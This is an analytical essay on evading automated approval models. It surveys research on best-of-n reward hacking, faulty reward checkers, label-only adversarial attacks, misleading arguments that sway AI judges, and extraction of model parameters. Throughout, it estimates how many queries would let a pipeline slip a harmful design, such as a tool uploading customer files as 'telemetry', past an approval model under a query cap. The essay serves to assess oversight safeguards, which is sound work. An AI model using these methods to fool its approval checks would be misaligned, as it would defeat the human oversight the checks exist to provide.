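*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy model in which quality falls much earlier and more steeply. True quality is proportional to u^12 × (1 − u), where u is the score's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality rises with the score until about the 92nd percentile, then drops to zero at the top. Average quality under best-of-n peaks at 12 or 13 candidates. At n = 156 it equals the average for one design taken at random, and for any larger n it is lower.

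They also trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons and used them to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, true quality rose and then fell. With others it fell from the start, so even choosing between two candidates reduced quality. In a few cases it fell or stayed flat and later recovered. No single number of candidates was safe for all the proxies, even though their training differed only in the amount of data, the noise in the labels and the random seed.

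Two studies from 2026 test true quality without relying on a second reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a small language model answer reasoning problems up to 512 times each, let a general-purpose reward model pick one answer, and checked whether it was correct. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, let a simulated robot choose among up to 75 candidate actions, using scores from a second simulation with deliberate errors, such as wrong object positions or an arm that responded too strongly.

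| Test | Fewer candidates | More candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Khalaf and colleagues, toy model (quality from 0 to 1) | 0.68 at n = 13 | 0.27 at n = 100 |
| Yu and colleagues, school maths (correct answers) | 79.3% at the best n | 71.5% at n = 512 |
| Yu and colleagues, harder maths | 11.5% at the best n | 8.5% at n = 512 |
| Yu and colleagues, mixed reasoning | 17.3% at the best n | 1.7% at n = 512 |
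| Khattar and colleagues, one group of tasks near people (completed safely) | 82% at n = 30 | 70% at n = 75 |
| Khattar and colleagues, all 60 tasks | 43.8% at n = 1 | 47.0% at n = 75 |

The collapse on mixed reasoning shows the risk of using a reward model outside the area it was trained for. The model gave high scores to long, step-by-step answers whether or not they were right, and a larger pool contained more of them. Yu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a second network on typical answers and lowering the score of any answer it identified as unfamiliar. On school maths, this kept accuracy at 81.1 percent with 512 candidates. An approval service could do the same, but it would also lower the scores of good but unusual designs.

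The robot results are milder. Khattar and colleagues singled out tasks near people because the effect there was strong. Over all tasks, more candidates still helped slightly, even with a faulty simulation. An accurate simulation would have raised safe completion to 49.8 percent.

One analysis comes close to an approval service with label-only answers. A filter removed every action that the simulation predicted to be unsafe, and the robot took the remaining action with the best task score. With wrong object positions, this rule chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions when it had five candidates and in 161 when it had 75. Some of the increase may come from situations where none of the first five candidates looked safe, so the rule chose nothing when it had only those five. Still, 15 times as many candidates produced only 1.7 times as many false approvals, so lowering the cap from 75 candidates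 to five would have prevented fewer than half of them.

### Why rare, large errors make small n dangerous

The slow decline in the experiments by Gao and colleagues depends on errors of moderate size. Suppose instead that the approval model is accurate about most designs but gives a near-perfect score to any tool whose uploads are labelled "telemetry", and that one design in 100 is an unacceptable tool of this kind. The chance that such a tool is among the candidates, and therefore wins, is just under 10 percent with ten candidates and 63 percent with 100, however accurate the other scores are.

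A heavy-tailed distribution produces very large values much more often than a normal distribution does. If errors are heavy-tailed, the largest of n errors soon exceeds any real difference in quality as n grows, so the design with the largest error gets the top score. The Lévy distribution is an extreme case, in which drawing ten times as many values makes the largest about a hundred times larger. The largest of ten standard Lévy errors has a median of about 140. If quality has a standard deviation of 2, the highest-scoring of ten designs is hardly better than one chosen at random.

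*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) reports a simulation of selecting the highest-scoring of n candidates, for n from 1 to 65,536. Each candidate's score was the sum of its true quality and an independent error. The selected candidate's quality kept rising with n when the errors were normally distributed, but never rose significantly above the average of unselected candidates when they followed a Lévy distribution.

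*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for moderately heavy tails. If the chance of a score above x falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ, the average score under best-of-n grows at most in proportion to (ln n)^(1/θ). Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises that bound by 22 percent if θ is 2, which roughly matches a normal distribution, and by 125 percent if θ is one half. The result doesn't cover the Lévy distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any function of this form.

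Converting scores to probabilities between 0 and 1 limits how large an error can look, but it doesn't help because best-of-n uses only the ranking, which stays the same. The distribution of an approval model's errors is also hard to learn from ordinary testing, since a sample of 1,000 designs will probably contain no example of a mistake that occurs once in 10,000.

### Faulty checkers

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, counted queries directly, though with simple programs instead of a learned model. The programs were checkers that decide whether a language model's output earns a reward in training. One checked answers to maths problems, and another checked tool calls, the structured commands a language model uses to operate other software. Ray deliberately put faults in them. The maths checker took the first number as the answer, so a wrong final answer could pass if the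 right number came first. The tool-call checker tested only whether the required fields were there.

Ray then drew outputs from a fixed pool of templates and counted the queries until a checker accepted a wrong one. This happened within two queries in 94 of 100 maths trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials, and within four queries in every trial. Strict versions of the checkers accepted no wrong outputs.

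Blind sampling would do about as well. In a separate test, the faulty tool-call checker accepted 87 percent of wrong outputs, and at that rate two independent draws include a false approval 98 percent of the time. The experiment therefore shows what happens when p is very large, but it can't show how large p is for a checker that someone has tried to get right. Ray's test of an existing open-source maths checker is more useful for that. The checker accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs, and in all 10 the right value appeared somewhere in the text without being marked as the final answer. Whether accepting them is an error depends on how strict the task is meant to be.

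Ray points out that the zero for the strict checkers should also be interpreted cautiously, because it covers only the cases in the test. Even 400 independent queries without a false approval would be compatible with a p of 0.75 percent. At that rate, the company's pipeline would have a better than even chance of a false approval every day.

Repairing the checker reduced false approvals more than restricting access to it did. Allowing two queries instead of four lowered the success rate in maths only from 100 percent to 94. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong outputs that the maths checker accepted from 83 percent to 23. At that rate, two independent draws would succeed only about 41 percent of the time. Programmers can make such a repair once they know the fault, but they would have to retrain a learned model, and it is harder to be sure that retraining has removed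 the fault.

### Kaggle and Chatbot Arena

Machine-learning competitions show what repeated selection does outside the laboratory. Kaggle has a public leaderboard and a private one, which uses a different set of hidden labels and decides the final places. The gap between a participant's two scores shows how much of the public score came from selection.

The gap between public and private scores is usually small. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of competitions, finds that the two generally move in parallel, though both vary considerably. But Blum and Hardt mention many posts on Kaggle's forums about public scores that turned out to be inflated. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a clear case from a competition on detecting the Higgs boson, which had close to 2,000 participants. One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise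 its public score. It led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. A plot of the team's results had a sharp peak on the public data but not on the private data.

Eighth out of nearly 2,000 is still a very good result, because sampling error has a light tail. On a leaderboard that measures accuracy on 4,000 labels, the luckiest of 1,000 equally good submissions would score about 0.026 above its true accuracy. That can reorder the leading teams, whose scores are close together, but it can't make a bad submission look excellent.

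Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 43 unreleased models that Meta was testing there, 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 on the image leaderboard.

If a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best, that variant's rating will be about two standard errors too high on average. This selection amounts to 2.3 nats, and a cap of 100 submissions would not prevent it. The real variants presumably differed in quality, so some of the winner's lead would be genuine, though we can't tell how much from the number of variants alone. Still, 27 tries are enough to matter when the leading candidates are close together.

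In both cases, fresh votes or labels can correct an inflated score. To correct a false approval, the company needs new verdicts from its reviewers on designs that the pipeline has already selected, because more answers from an approval model would not correct it.

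## How many queries does a deliberate black-box search need?

In the best-of-n experiments, later candidates did not depend on earlier scores. A deliberate search is usually adaptive, so each query can build on earlier answers. It is a black-box search if the searcher sees only the model's answers and not its parameters. Researchers have mostly used image classifiers to measure how many queries such searches need.

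In the usual test, researchers take a picture that a classifier labels correctly and look for a slightly altered version that it labels wrongly. They limit how far each pixel may change so that the picture looks almost the same to people. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular label.

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) collects 59 black-box attacks published from 2017 to 2023. Thirty of them prepare their images on a surrogate model that the attacker can query without limit. The other 29 query the classifier itself and use either its scores (score-based search) or only its labels (label-only search).

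### Slopes, boundaries and dimensions

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, each a dimension of the search. To find out how the score changes with one number, a searcher can change that number slightly and submit the picture again. Doing this for every number gives the slope of the score, the direction in which it rises fastest. But that takes about 150,000 queries for a single picture, or more than four years at the company's limit of 100 queries a day.

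Searchers therefore settle for a rough estimate of the slope. They shift the whole picture in q random directions at right angles to each other, then add the directions together, weighting each by how much it changed the score. The cosine of the angle between this estimate and the true slope measures its accuracy, with 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for a useless one. In d dimensions, the square of the cosine averages q/d, so a search in ten times as many dimensions needs ten times as many queries for an equally good estimate.

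Labels give no slope in most places, because a small change to a picture rarely changes its label. The searcher first has to find the decision boundary, where one label gives way to another. With one picture on each side, testing the point halfway between them and repeating this ten times narrows the gap to a thousandth of its original width. From a point on the boundary, a single query then shows whether a small turn in some direction brings the boundary closer. According to Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, the squared cosine from q such queries averages

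(1/d) × (1 + 2(q − 1)/π)

For large q this is about 64 percent of the figure for scores. A five-decimal score can carry almost 17 times as many bits as a label, yet at the boundary a label-only searcher needs only about 1.6 times as many queries to estimate the slope equally well. Most of the extra queries in label-only search go to finding the boundary and measuring the distance to it again after each step. A searcher with no approved example to start from can't begin, and is back to getting only rejections.

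For small pictures with 3,072 numbers, the formula gives a squared cosine of about 0.01, or a cosine of about 0.1, after 48 label-only queries at the boundary. A searcher who drew directions at random, without learning from the answers, would need around 50 million draws for an even chance of finding a direction that good.

Even a cosine of 0.1 can be enough, because small changes to thousands of pixels add up. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which attacks succeeded more than 70 percent of the time after finding the right direction for only the most influential 20 to 30 percent of pixel values.

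A searcher saves the most queries by searching fewer dimensions. Neighbouring pixels often need to change in the same direction, so a searcher can change them in groups. Liu and colleagues' attack works with roughly 6,000 to 20,000 groups instead of 150,000 individual numbers. At 6,000, the formula gives a squared cosine 25 times as high for the same number of queries, as long as some combination of the groups can still fool the classifier.

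That proviso can fail. In *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Khine, Li and colleagues (2026) search a neural network's compressed description of the picture instead of its pixels. They point out that earlier attacks of this kind often stalled because the compressed space contained few or no suitable pictures. To fix this, they add the difference between two decompressed pictures to the original, which can double the number of dimensions available.

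A searcher can also save queries by starting in a good place. Liu and colleagues choose the first pattern of changes from statistics of the picture itself, which takes no queries. On a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1, the boundary was on average 0.078 away along this pattern, compared with 0.363 along random noise. They also measured what each of their two improvements contributed against one classifier with a cap of 500 queries:

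| | Older, rigid grouping | New grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 52.5% | 70.5% |
| Informed start | 77% | 85.5% |

The informed start on its own helped more than the better search. An engineer who already suspects which details of a description sway an approval model would have a similar advantage.

### From 2018 to 2026

The Boundary Attack (2018), one of the earliest label-only methods, moves along the decision boundary at random and makes little use of earlier answers. HopSkipJump (2020) estimates the slope of the boundary from batches of queries. Xu and colleagues recently made slope-based methods faster by adding momentum, so each step also follows the trend of earlier steps.

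RayS, also from 2020, doesn't use slopes. It pushes every number in the picture up or down by the same amount, then reverses the direction for large blocks and later for smaller ones, keeping each reversal that brings the boundary closer. ADBA, from 2025, compares two reversals instead of measuring the exact distance for each. DPAttack, by Liu and colleagues, adds the informed start and the new grouping.

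They tested these methods on 200 ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. It returned only a label, out of 1,000 possible ones, and a method succeeded if it produced any wrong label. The methods could change each colour value by at most 0.05, about 13 of 256 brightness levels.

| Query cap | HopSkipJump (2020) | RayS (2020) | ADBA (2025) | DPAttack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
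| 20 | 6.5% | 2% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 3,000 | 23% | 97.5% | 99% | 100% |

With only 200 photographs, differences of a few points could be due to chance, and the 100 percent success rate in the last row is compatible with a true failure rate of 1 percent. But the number of queries needed has clearly fallen. RayS succeeded on about half of the photographs with a cap of 200 queries, ADBA with 100 and DPAttack with 50. A cap that was barely acceptable against RayS in 2020 would therefore have been about four times too high by 2026.

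An operator who tested with HopSkipJump would have made a much larger mistake. At a cap of 500, about four in five searches would have failed, and raising the cap to 3,000 would have made almost no difference. The operator might have concluded that the classifier was robust, although DPAttack succeeds on 92 percent of the photographs with 500 queries. HopSkipJump's age is not the only reason for its poor results, since RayS came out in the same year and reached 70.5 percent, while another slope-based attack, from 2025, reached only 19 percent. A cap tested against a single attack can look much safer than it is, and even testing against the best available attack gives only a lower limit on what a later one could do.

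The table also shows that lowering the cap moderately achieves little. DPAttack still succeeds 66 percent of the time when the cap drops from 500 queries to 100, and 39.5 percent of the time with only 20. At a cap of 3,000, successful searches took a median of 39 queries but a mean of 180, because a few difficult photographs used most of the queries. Zheng and colleagues find that inputs far from the decision boundary take more queries across different kinds of attack. If approval models behave similarly, a cap will mainly stop searches that start from blatantly unacceptable designs, and borderline designs will get through in a few queries.

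### Harder models and harder goals

ResNet-50 is a fairly easy target. Zheng and colleagues observe that more complex classifiers, which have smoother boundaries, take more queries to attack. Liu and colleagues also attacked a large version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, using a different set of photographs. DPAttack succeeded on 67.5 percent of them with 500 queries and 88.5 percent with 3,000. In their tests, it reached 100 percent only at a cap of 40,000. An approval model would probably be large too, so the ResNet-50 figures may understate the number of queries a search would need.

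Adversarial training made a bigger difference. Developers using this method add altered inputs with the correct labels to the training data, so that the model learns to classify them correctly. With 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 48.5 percent of photographs against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier, compared with 97.5 percent against ResNet-50. An operator would have to lower the cap to 50 queries to hold DPAttack to about half of the photographs on ResNet-50. By that comparison, adversarial training had about the same effect as a twentyfold cut in the query cap, though the two classifiers also differ in design. On small pictures with ten possible labels, DPAttack's success rate against an adversarially trained classifier was 21 percent.

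Successful attacks on the trained ImageNet classifier took a median of 90 queries, far below the cap of 1,000. This suggests a much longer search would still have failed on many of the remaining photographs. Drexler's crowd-sourced search for false approvals would be adversarial training for an approval model.

Targeted attacks need many more queries, because the searcher has to reach one particular label. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many, using label-only answers on 1,000 pictures from each of three collections. Its attack starts with at least one example of the target label, uses varied versions of it to find a promising direction, and refines that direction with the method from RayS. The attack could change each colour value by up to 0.2 for ImageNet, four times the limit Liu and colleagues used, and by up to 0.03 for the smaller pictures.

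| Pictures and examples given | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labels, one example | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81% |
| 100 labels, one example | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| ImageNet (1,000 labels), one example | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet, 30 examples | 36.2% | 50.9% | 71.3% | 77.4% |

The looser limit explains why ImageNet looks easier to attack than the 100-label dataset. Adversarial training helped more against targeted attacks than against untargeted ones. With 5,000 queries, it reduced the targeted attack success rate on the ten-label dataset from 81 percent to 5.7 percent.

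The ranking of the older attacks reversed when the attacks were targeted. Within 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 35.5 percent of ImageNet pictures and RayS succeeded on none. An operator who had chosen RayS as a test because of its untargeted results would have drawn the wrong conclusion about targeted attacks.

### Text and typed decisions

Nobody appears to have published comparable figures for a model trained to predict human approval, or for a reward model under an adaptive search with a fixed query cap. The closest measurements are of models that classify or judge text.

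*RL-ATTACK* (2026) describes an attack on a language model that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The attack reduced the model's accuracy to 2 percent within 20 queries. However, the attacking program first learns from the target model's responses, so a query cap on an approval model would have to include those training queries as well.

Typed decision models are closer to an approval model. These language models return a decision instead of text. The decision can be the probability that a statement is true, one of several options, or a level on a scale. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one with 862 questions on subjects including customer support, content moderation and whether an AI agent is using a tool correctly. The search used the probabilities in the model's answers. For most of the twelve kinds of edit, another language model proposed changes,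 was given how far each one moved the decision, and proposed more.

In a sample of 465 pairs of a question and a kind of edit, a single proposal turned 13.1 percent of correct decisions into wrong ones. Searches that ended within 24 queries brought the figure to 29 percent. The full search, capped at 64 to 1,024 queries depending on the kind of edit, brought it to 43.2 percent. Resubmitting unchanged questions produced wrong answers only 0.17 percent of the time, so random variation can't explain the result.

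A searcher who could try every kind of edit would do much better. At least one kind of edit produced a wrong answer for 91.5 percent of the questions that the model originally answered correctly. The searches took about a million queries, or roughly 1,200 per question. At 100 queries a day, the company's pipeline could submit 1,200 in 12 days, and a budget of 5,000 would cover about four such searches.

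The number of queries depended heavily on what the search changed. Successful searches that altered individual characters took a median of 578 queries, and those that substituted synonyms took 109. Searches that added a misleading argument or other context typically needed 24. Adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer succeeded 77.2 percent of the time, while substituting synonyms succeeded 9.1 percent. A question has far fewer plausible arguments about it than ways to change its letters, so a language model that proposes arguments has a much smaller space to search. Kumar and Garrabrant worried about designs that come with persuasive supporting arguments, and these results suggest that such arguments could sway an automated judge too.

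*FlipJev* (2026) reports that a score-based search on a typed decision model succeeded for 11 of 28 e-mail questions, after a median of 1,287 queries. Successes were still accumulating at the cap of 2,000 queries.

Typed decision models aren't approval models, though. Hu and colleagues compared the decisions with reference answers, 586 of which were the model's own stable answers to the unaltered questions. A panel of language models agreed with nearly all of those 586 answers. But an approval model has to predict what people would say, and agreement among models doesn't establish that.

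### What changes with an approval model

When a model can only approve or reject, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same, because the only way to overturn a rejection is to obtain an approval. This probably makes the search harder than an untargeted attack on ImageNet, where a photograph of one breed of dog may lie close to several other breeds, any of which would count as a wrong label. An attacker with a harmful design has to cross the single boundary between rejection and approval, which may be far away.

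But approvals are common, so the search should be easier than a targeted attack on ImageNet, where the target is one label in 1,000. The company's pipeline may also receive dozens of approvals each day, which can serve as examples. In Yuan and colleagues' ImageNet tests, using 30 examples instead of one nearly doubled the success rate at 5,000 queries.

Text and code are discrete, so there is no halfway point between two words, and changing one character can stop a program from running. Methods that follow a slope or bisect the distance between two pictures therefore do not carry over directly. Searches through small edits take more queries as a result, as the median of 578 for character changes suggests. But a language model can narrow the search by proposing whole sentences or functions that make sense.

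The largest reduction in queries comes from the searcher not having to keep a proposal to an approval model close to an original. The company will judge a rewritten file synchroniser by what it does, not by its resemblance to the old one. An attack on an image classifier, by contrast, has to keep its changes small. Without that limit, an attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat and get a different label in one query. Label-only attacks often begin with such a picture and use their queries to make it resemble the original.

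The searcher has to make sure that the approved proposal is still harmful, rather than close to the original. This requirement is stricter in one respect, because no simple formula measures harm, whereas anyone can calculate how far a picture has changed. A change may win approval by removing what made the proposal harmful. The better the approval model, the more often this will happen, because the details that sway it will be the ones that matter to people.

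Hu and colleagues had a similar difficulty, since an edit to a question can change its correct answer. Reordering the options or the evidence doesn't change the answer, so they had language models check only the edits that added or rewrote text. Of 7,802 edited questions, they kept the 5,586 whose original answer still held. For edits that added wrong options closely resembling the right one, this check reduced the measured success rate from 38.4 percent to 8.3 percent. A search can therefore look far more effective than it is if every approval counts as a success. Someone who wants a harmful design has to check each approved design, discard the harmless ones and keep searching, which takes more work and more queries.

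How much this protects the company depends on the model's input. If the input is only a description, an engineer can leave the harmful program unchanged and just reword a few sentences until the model approves. If the input also includes the program, the engineer has to disguise what the program does without breaking it, which is presumably harder.

Running the program would add a check that doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. For example, a test could show the program uploading customer files even if its description doesn't mention this. In a small test by Ray, a checker that relied on visible tests and printed output accepted all 16 incorrect programs, while one with hidden tests rejected all 16 and accepted the four correct ones. Twenty programs are too few to show how reliable hidden tests are, and tests can't catch harm that nobody thought to test for.

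## How many queries does it take to reconstruct the approval model?

The number of queries needed to reconstruct the approval model depends mostly on how good the copy has to be. Reconstruction means copying the whole model, whereas a black-box search only has to find one false approval.

### Accuracy, fidelity and exact recovery

Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish three goals. An accurate copy gives correct answers on ordinary inputs. A faithful copy gives the same answers as the original, even where the original is wrong. A functionally equivalent copy agrees with the original on every possible input, which in practice means recovering its parameters. Answers alone can't determine the parameters uniquely, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. In many networks, for example, doubling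 a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged.

An approval model's answer is correct if it matches what people would decide after full consideration. Suppose the model wrongly approves tools that describe their uploads as "telemetry". An accurate copy, which gives the correct answer, would reject these tools. A faithful copy, which reproduces the model's answer, would approve them, so anyone searching for the model's false approvals needs a faithful copy.

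A copy that agrees with the approval model on most designs may not help find the model's false approvals. If the model is wrong about 2 percent of designs, a copy that perfectly predicts people's judgments agrees with the model 98 percent of the time but reproduces none of its false approvals.

### Logistic models

The easiest model to copy is a logistic model, which multiplies each of d inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability:

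p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Here x stands for the inputs, w for the weights and b for the constant. Rearranging gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The searcher chose x and the model returned p, so each answer gives a linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns. It takes d + 1 answers to solve for them, as long as no equation follows from the others. Suppose a plain file synchroniser gets a probability of 0.50, which makes the left side 0. If the same design with a prompt before each upload gets 0.73, the left side is about 1, so the weight on that prompt is about 1.

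In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues copied logistic models this way with 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested. They also trained a model to recognise handwritten digits on Amazon's prediction service, then copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

For a model with 1,000 inputs, the method takes 1,001 queries. The company's pipeline could make them in just over ten days, using about a fifth of a 5,000-query budget. But the method needs precise probabilities. If the service rounds to one decimal place, an answer of 0.7 means only that the left side of the equation is between 0.62 and 1.10, and the searcher needs more queries to narrow down the weights.

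Label-only answers further raise the number of queries needed. Suppose each of the 1,000 weights independently takes one of 1,024 equally likely values, which is 10 bits per weight. There are 2^10,000 possible models, even without counting the constant. Q label-only answers can form at most 2^Q different sequences, so identifying the right model with certainty takes at least 10,000 queries. With a budget of 5,000 queries, the chance of identifying it is at most 2^(−5,000).

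The transcript bound also applies to reconstruction, where it gives real protection. The chance of guessing a complete set of independent weights in advance is extremely small, which follows from counting the weights, but nobody can show the same for a false approval. By the same count, reconstruction takes at least about 600 answers if scores have five decimal places and about 2,900 if they have one.

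An approximate copy needs less information. An engineer can also partly predict the weights, for example by guessing that deleting files without asking counts against a design. Tramèr and colleagues tried four label-only methods on their logistic models. The most efficient for large budgets calculated the weights from points on the decision boundary. It took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations required. The most efficient for small budgets trained a copy on the answers so far, queried the inputs that the copy classified with the least confidence, and retrained it. After 827 queries on average, its copies agreed with the originals on more than 99 percent of inputs.

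That is about 20 queries per unknown number. If the ratio held for 1,000 inputs, a copy of similar quality would take about 20,000 queries, or 200 days at the company's rate limit. With a budget of 5,000 queries, the searcher would get a worse copy, but it would probably still be of some use.

A pipeline submits designs rather than lists of numbers, so it can't use the boundary method, which requires setting the model's inputs directly. Retraining worked about as well in a test where the service converted the inputs itself, but that conversion was much simpler than turning text into numbers.

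Explanations can also make copying easier. Tramèr and colleagues also attacked decision trees, which sort an input through a series of tests. BigML, a company that hosted such trees, accepted forms with blank fields and listed the fields that had affected each answer. These features cut the queries needed to copy one tree with 318 endpoints from 101,057 to 29,609. An approval service that reports which part of a design led to a rejection would reveal similar information.

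### A public model with a private last layer

Modern approval models would probably be large neural networks, but some could be nearly as easy to copy as a logistic model. Developers often take a public language model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers, and add a final layer that turns the list into a score. If the company trains only this final layer, a searcher who knows which public model it used can compute the list for any design without a query. If the list has 4,096 numbers, 4,097 precise scores are enough to recover the layer, however many parameters the public model has. This is within a budget of 5,000 queries. Returning only labels, or retraining the whole network, would prevent this calculation.

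*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyses how well a final layer of this kind can be learned from people's choices between two outputs. The log odds of a person picking the first output equal its reward minus the second's. With d weights and n comparisons, the typical error in the predicted reward differences is proportional to the square root of d/n.

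If most choices are close to even, the average squared error in the log odds is about 4d/n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of comparisons. With 1,000 weights and 100,000 comparisons, the typical error is therefore 0.2, or about 5 percentage points of probability. Halving that error takes four times as many comparisons.

The 100,000 comparisons are five times the 20,000 labels in the estimate for a logistic model. People's choices are partly random, while a service that stores its answers gives the same answer whenever a query is repeated. A searcher can also query designs close to the service's decision boundary. But the two figures measure different kinds of error, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

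The error in Zhu and colleagues' result is an average over pairs like those in the data. If no design in the data mentions telemetry, the comparisons provide no information about the weight on that word. A copy made from ordinary submissions has the same weakness, and it predicts worst on the unusual designs where false approvals are likely to be found.

### Copies made by training

A searcher that can't write down equations for the model usually collects its answers and trains a new model on them. The new model can agree well with the original on ordinary inputs after relatively few queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied a small neural network with 2,225 parameters that returned five probabilities per query. After 1,112 queries, about half the number of parameters, their copy gave the same label as the original on 98.2 percent of test cases, but on only 94.3 percent of random inputs. After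 11,125 queries, both figures exceeded 99.9 percent.

Unlabelled examples save many more queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied classifiers for two collections of small pictures, each with ten possible labels. One version of the copy learned only from pictures that the original had labelled. The other also learned from the rest of the original's training pictures, without their labels, by guessing labels and checking that the guesses stayed consistent when the pictures changed slightly. The table gives the share of test pictures on which copy and original agreed.

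| Pictures and method | 250 queries | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, labelled pictures only | 79.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| House numbers, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| Animals and vehicles, labelled pictures only | 53.6% | 74.0% | 87.4% |
| Animals and vehicles, with unlabelled pictures | 88.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |

In both collections, 250 queries with unlabelled pictures produced a better copy than 4,000 without them. The company's pipeline can generate unlimited unlabelled designs, so it may see a similar gain, though its designs would not match the approval model's training data as closely as these pictures matched the training data of the models being copied. An approval decision also carries at most one bit of information, compared with 3.3 for a choice among ten labels.

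Jagielski and colleagues also tried a classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion private Instagram pictures. They trained a copy on about 130,000 public pictures labelled by this classifier, along with unlabelled ones. The copy's five best guesses included the original's answer 88.2 percent of the time. But a model trained in the same way on the public labels for those pictures, without any queries, reached 86.3 percent. Most of the agreement therefore came from knowledge of the task, and the classifier's answers added less than two points. Similarly, if an approval model learned largely from published writing, a query cap might protect only the part that isn't already public.

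### Whether copies repeat the original's mistakes

Agreement on ordinary inputs is weak evidence about false approvals, but the picture experiments provide some evidence about shared mistakes. The original classifier of animals and vehicles misclassified 4.25 percent of the test pictures. After 4,000 queries, the better copy classified 93.3 percent of them correctly and agreed with the original on 94.0 percent, so it repeated between a sixth and three fifths of the original's mistakes. The range was almost the same after 250 queries. The additional 3,750 queries made the copy more accurate but may not have made it repeat more of the original's mistakes.

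Even a sixth could be plenty for a search, because the searcher needs only one false approval. The searcher would still have to work out which of the copy's approvals were mistakes and whether the original made the same ones.

In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues measured how faithful a copy can be under nearly ideal conditions. They used pictures of clothing and gave the copying process details of how the original was trained. The copies agreed with the original on 93.4 percent of test pictures. Using the same random seeds raised this only to 93.7 percent, because tiny differences in the hardware's arithmetic still changed the course of training. Agreement fell to between 65 and 74 percent on pictures altered to fool the original, and to between 59 and 66 percent on random noise.

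*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) repeats 93.4 percent as the maximum fidelity a copy reached in this study. Copies of the house-number classifier reached 97.6 percent, so the lower figure isn't a general ceiling. The drop on altered pictures matters more here, because a search for false approvals also uses unusual inputs. A trained copy could suggest candidates, but the searcher would still need some queries to check them against the original.

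### Recovering the parameters of a neural network

Researchers have calculated the parameters directly to get a functionally equivalent copy. Most of this work concerns networks with rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not. As the network's input moves along a straight line, its output therefore follows a line with sharp bends, and each bend occurs where one neuron switches on or off.

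A searcher can find a bend with as few as five queries. Suppose the output is 0 at position 0, where it rises by 1 per step, and 16 at position 10, where it rises by 2 per step. Lines extended from the two ends at these slopes meet at position 4, where both have the value 4. If the output there is also 4, the stretch almost certainly contains only one bend. This takes two queries at each end, to get the output and the slope, and one at position 4.

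The change in slope at a bend comes entirely from the neuron that switches. Measuring this change in every input direction gives the relative sizes of that neuron's weights. Jagielski and colleagues repeated this for every neuron in the first layer, settled the signs with a few more queries, and solved for the last layer with ordinary algebra. Their method works only for networks with one hidden layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) presents a more precise method that also handles deeper networks.

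| Source | Parameters | Queries | Time at 100 queries a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 12,500 | 150,000 | 4 years |
| Jagielski and colleagues | 100,000 | 1.2 million | 33 years |
| Carlini and colleagues | 4,000 | 370,000 | 10 years |
| Carlini and colleagues | 100,000 | 3 million | 81 years |

Jagielski and colleagues' smaller copy agreed with the original on all 10,000 test pictures, and their larger copy disagreed on two. For the larger network in Carlini and colleagues' work, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about three parts in 100 million on any input.

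Both methods need very precise answers because they calculate slopes from small differences between nearly equal numbers. Jagielski and colleagues say that adding noise, withholding some of the probabilities or returning only labels would each defeat their attack.

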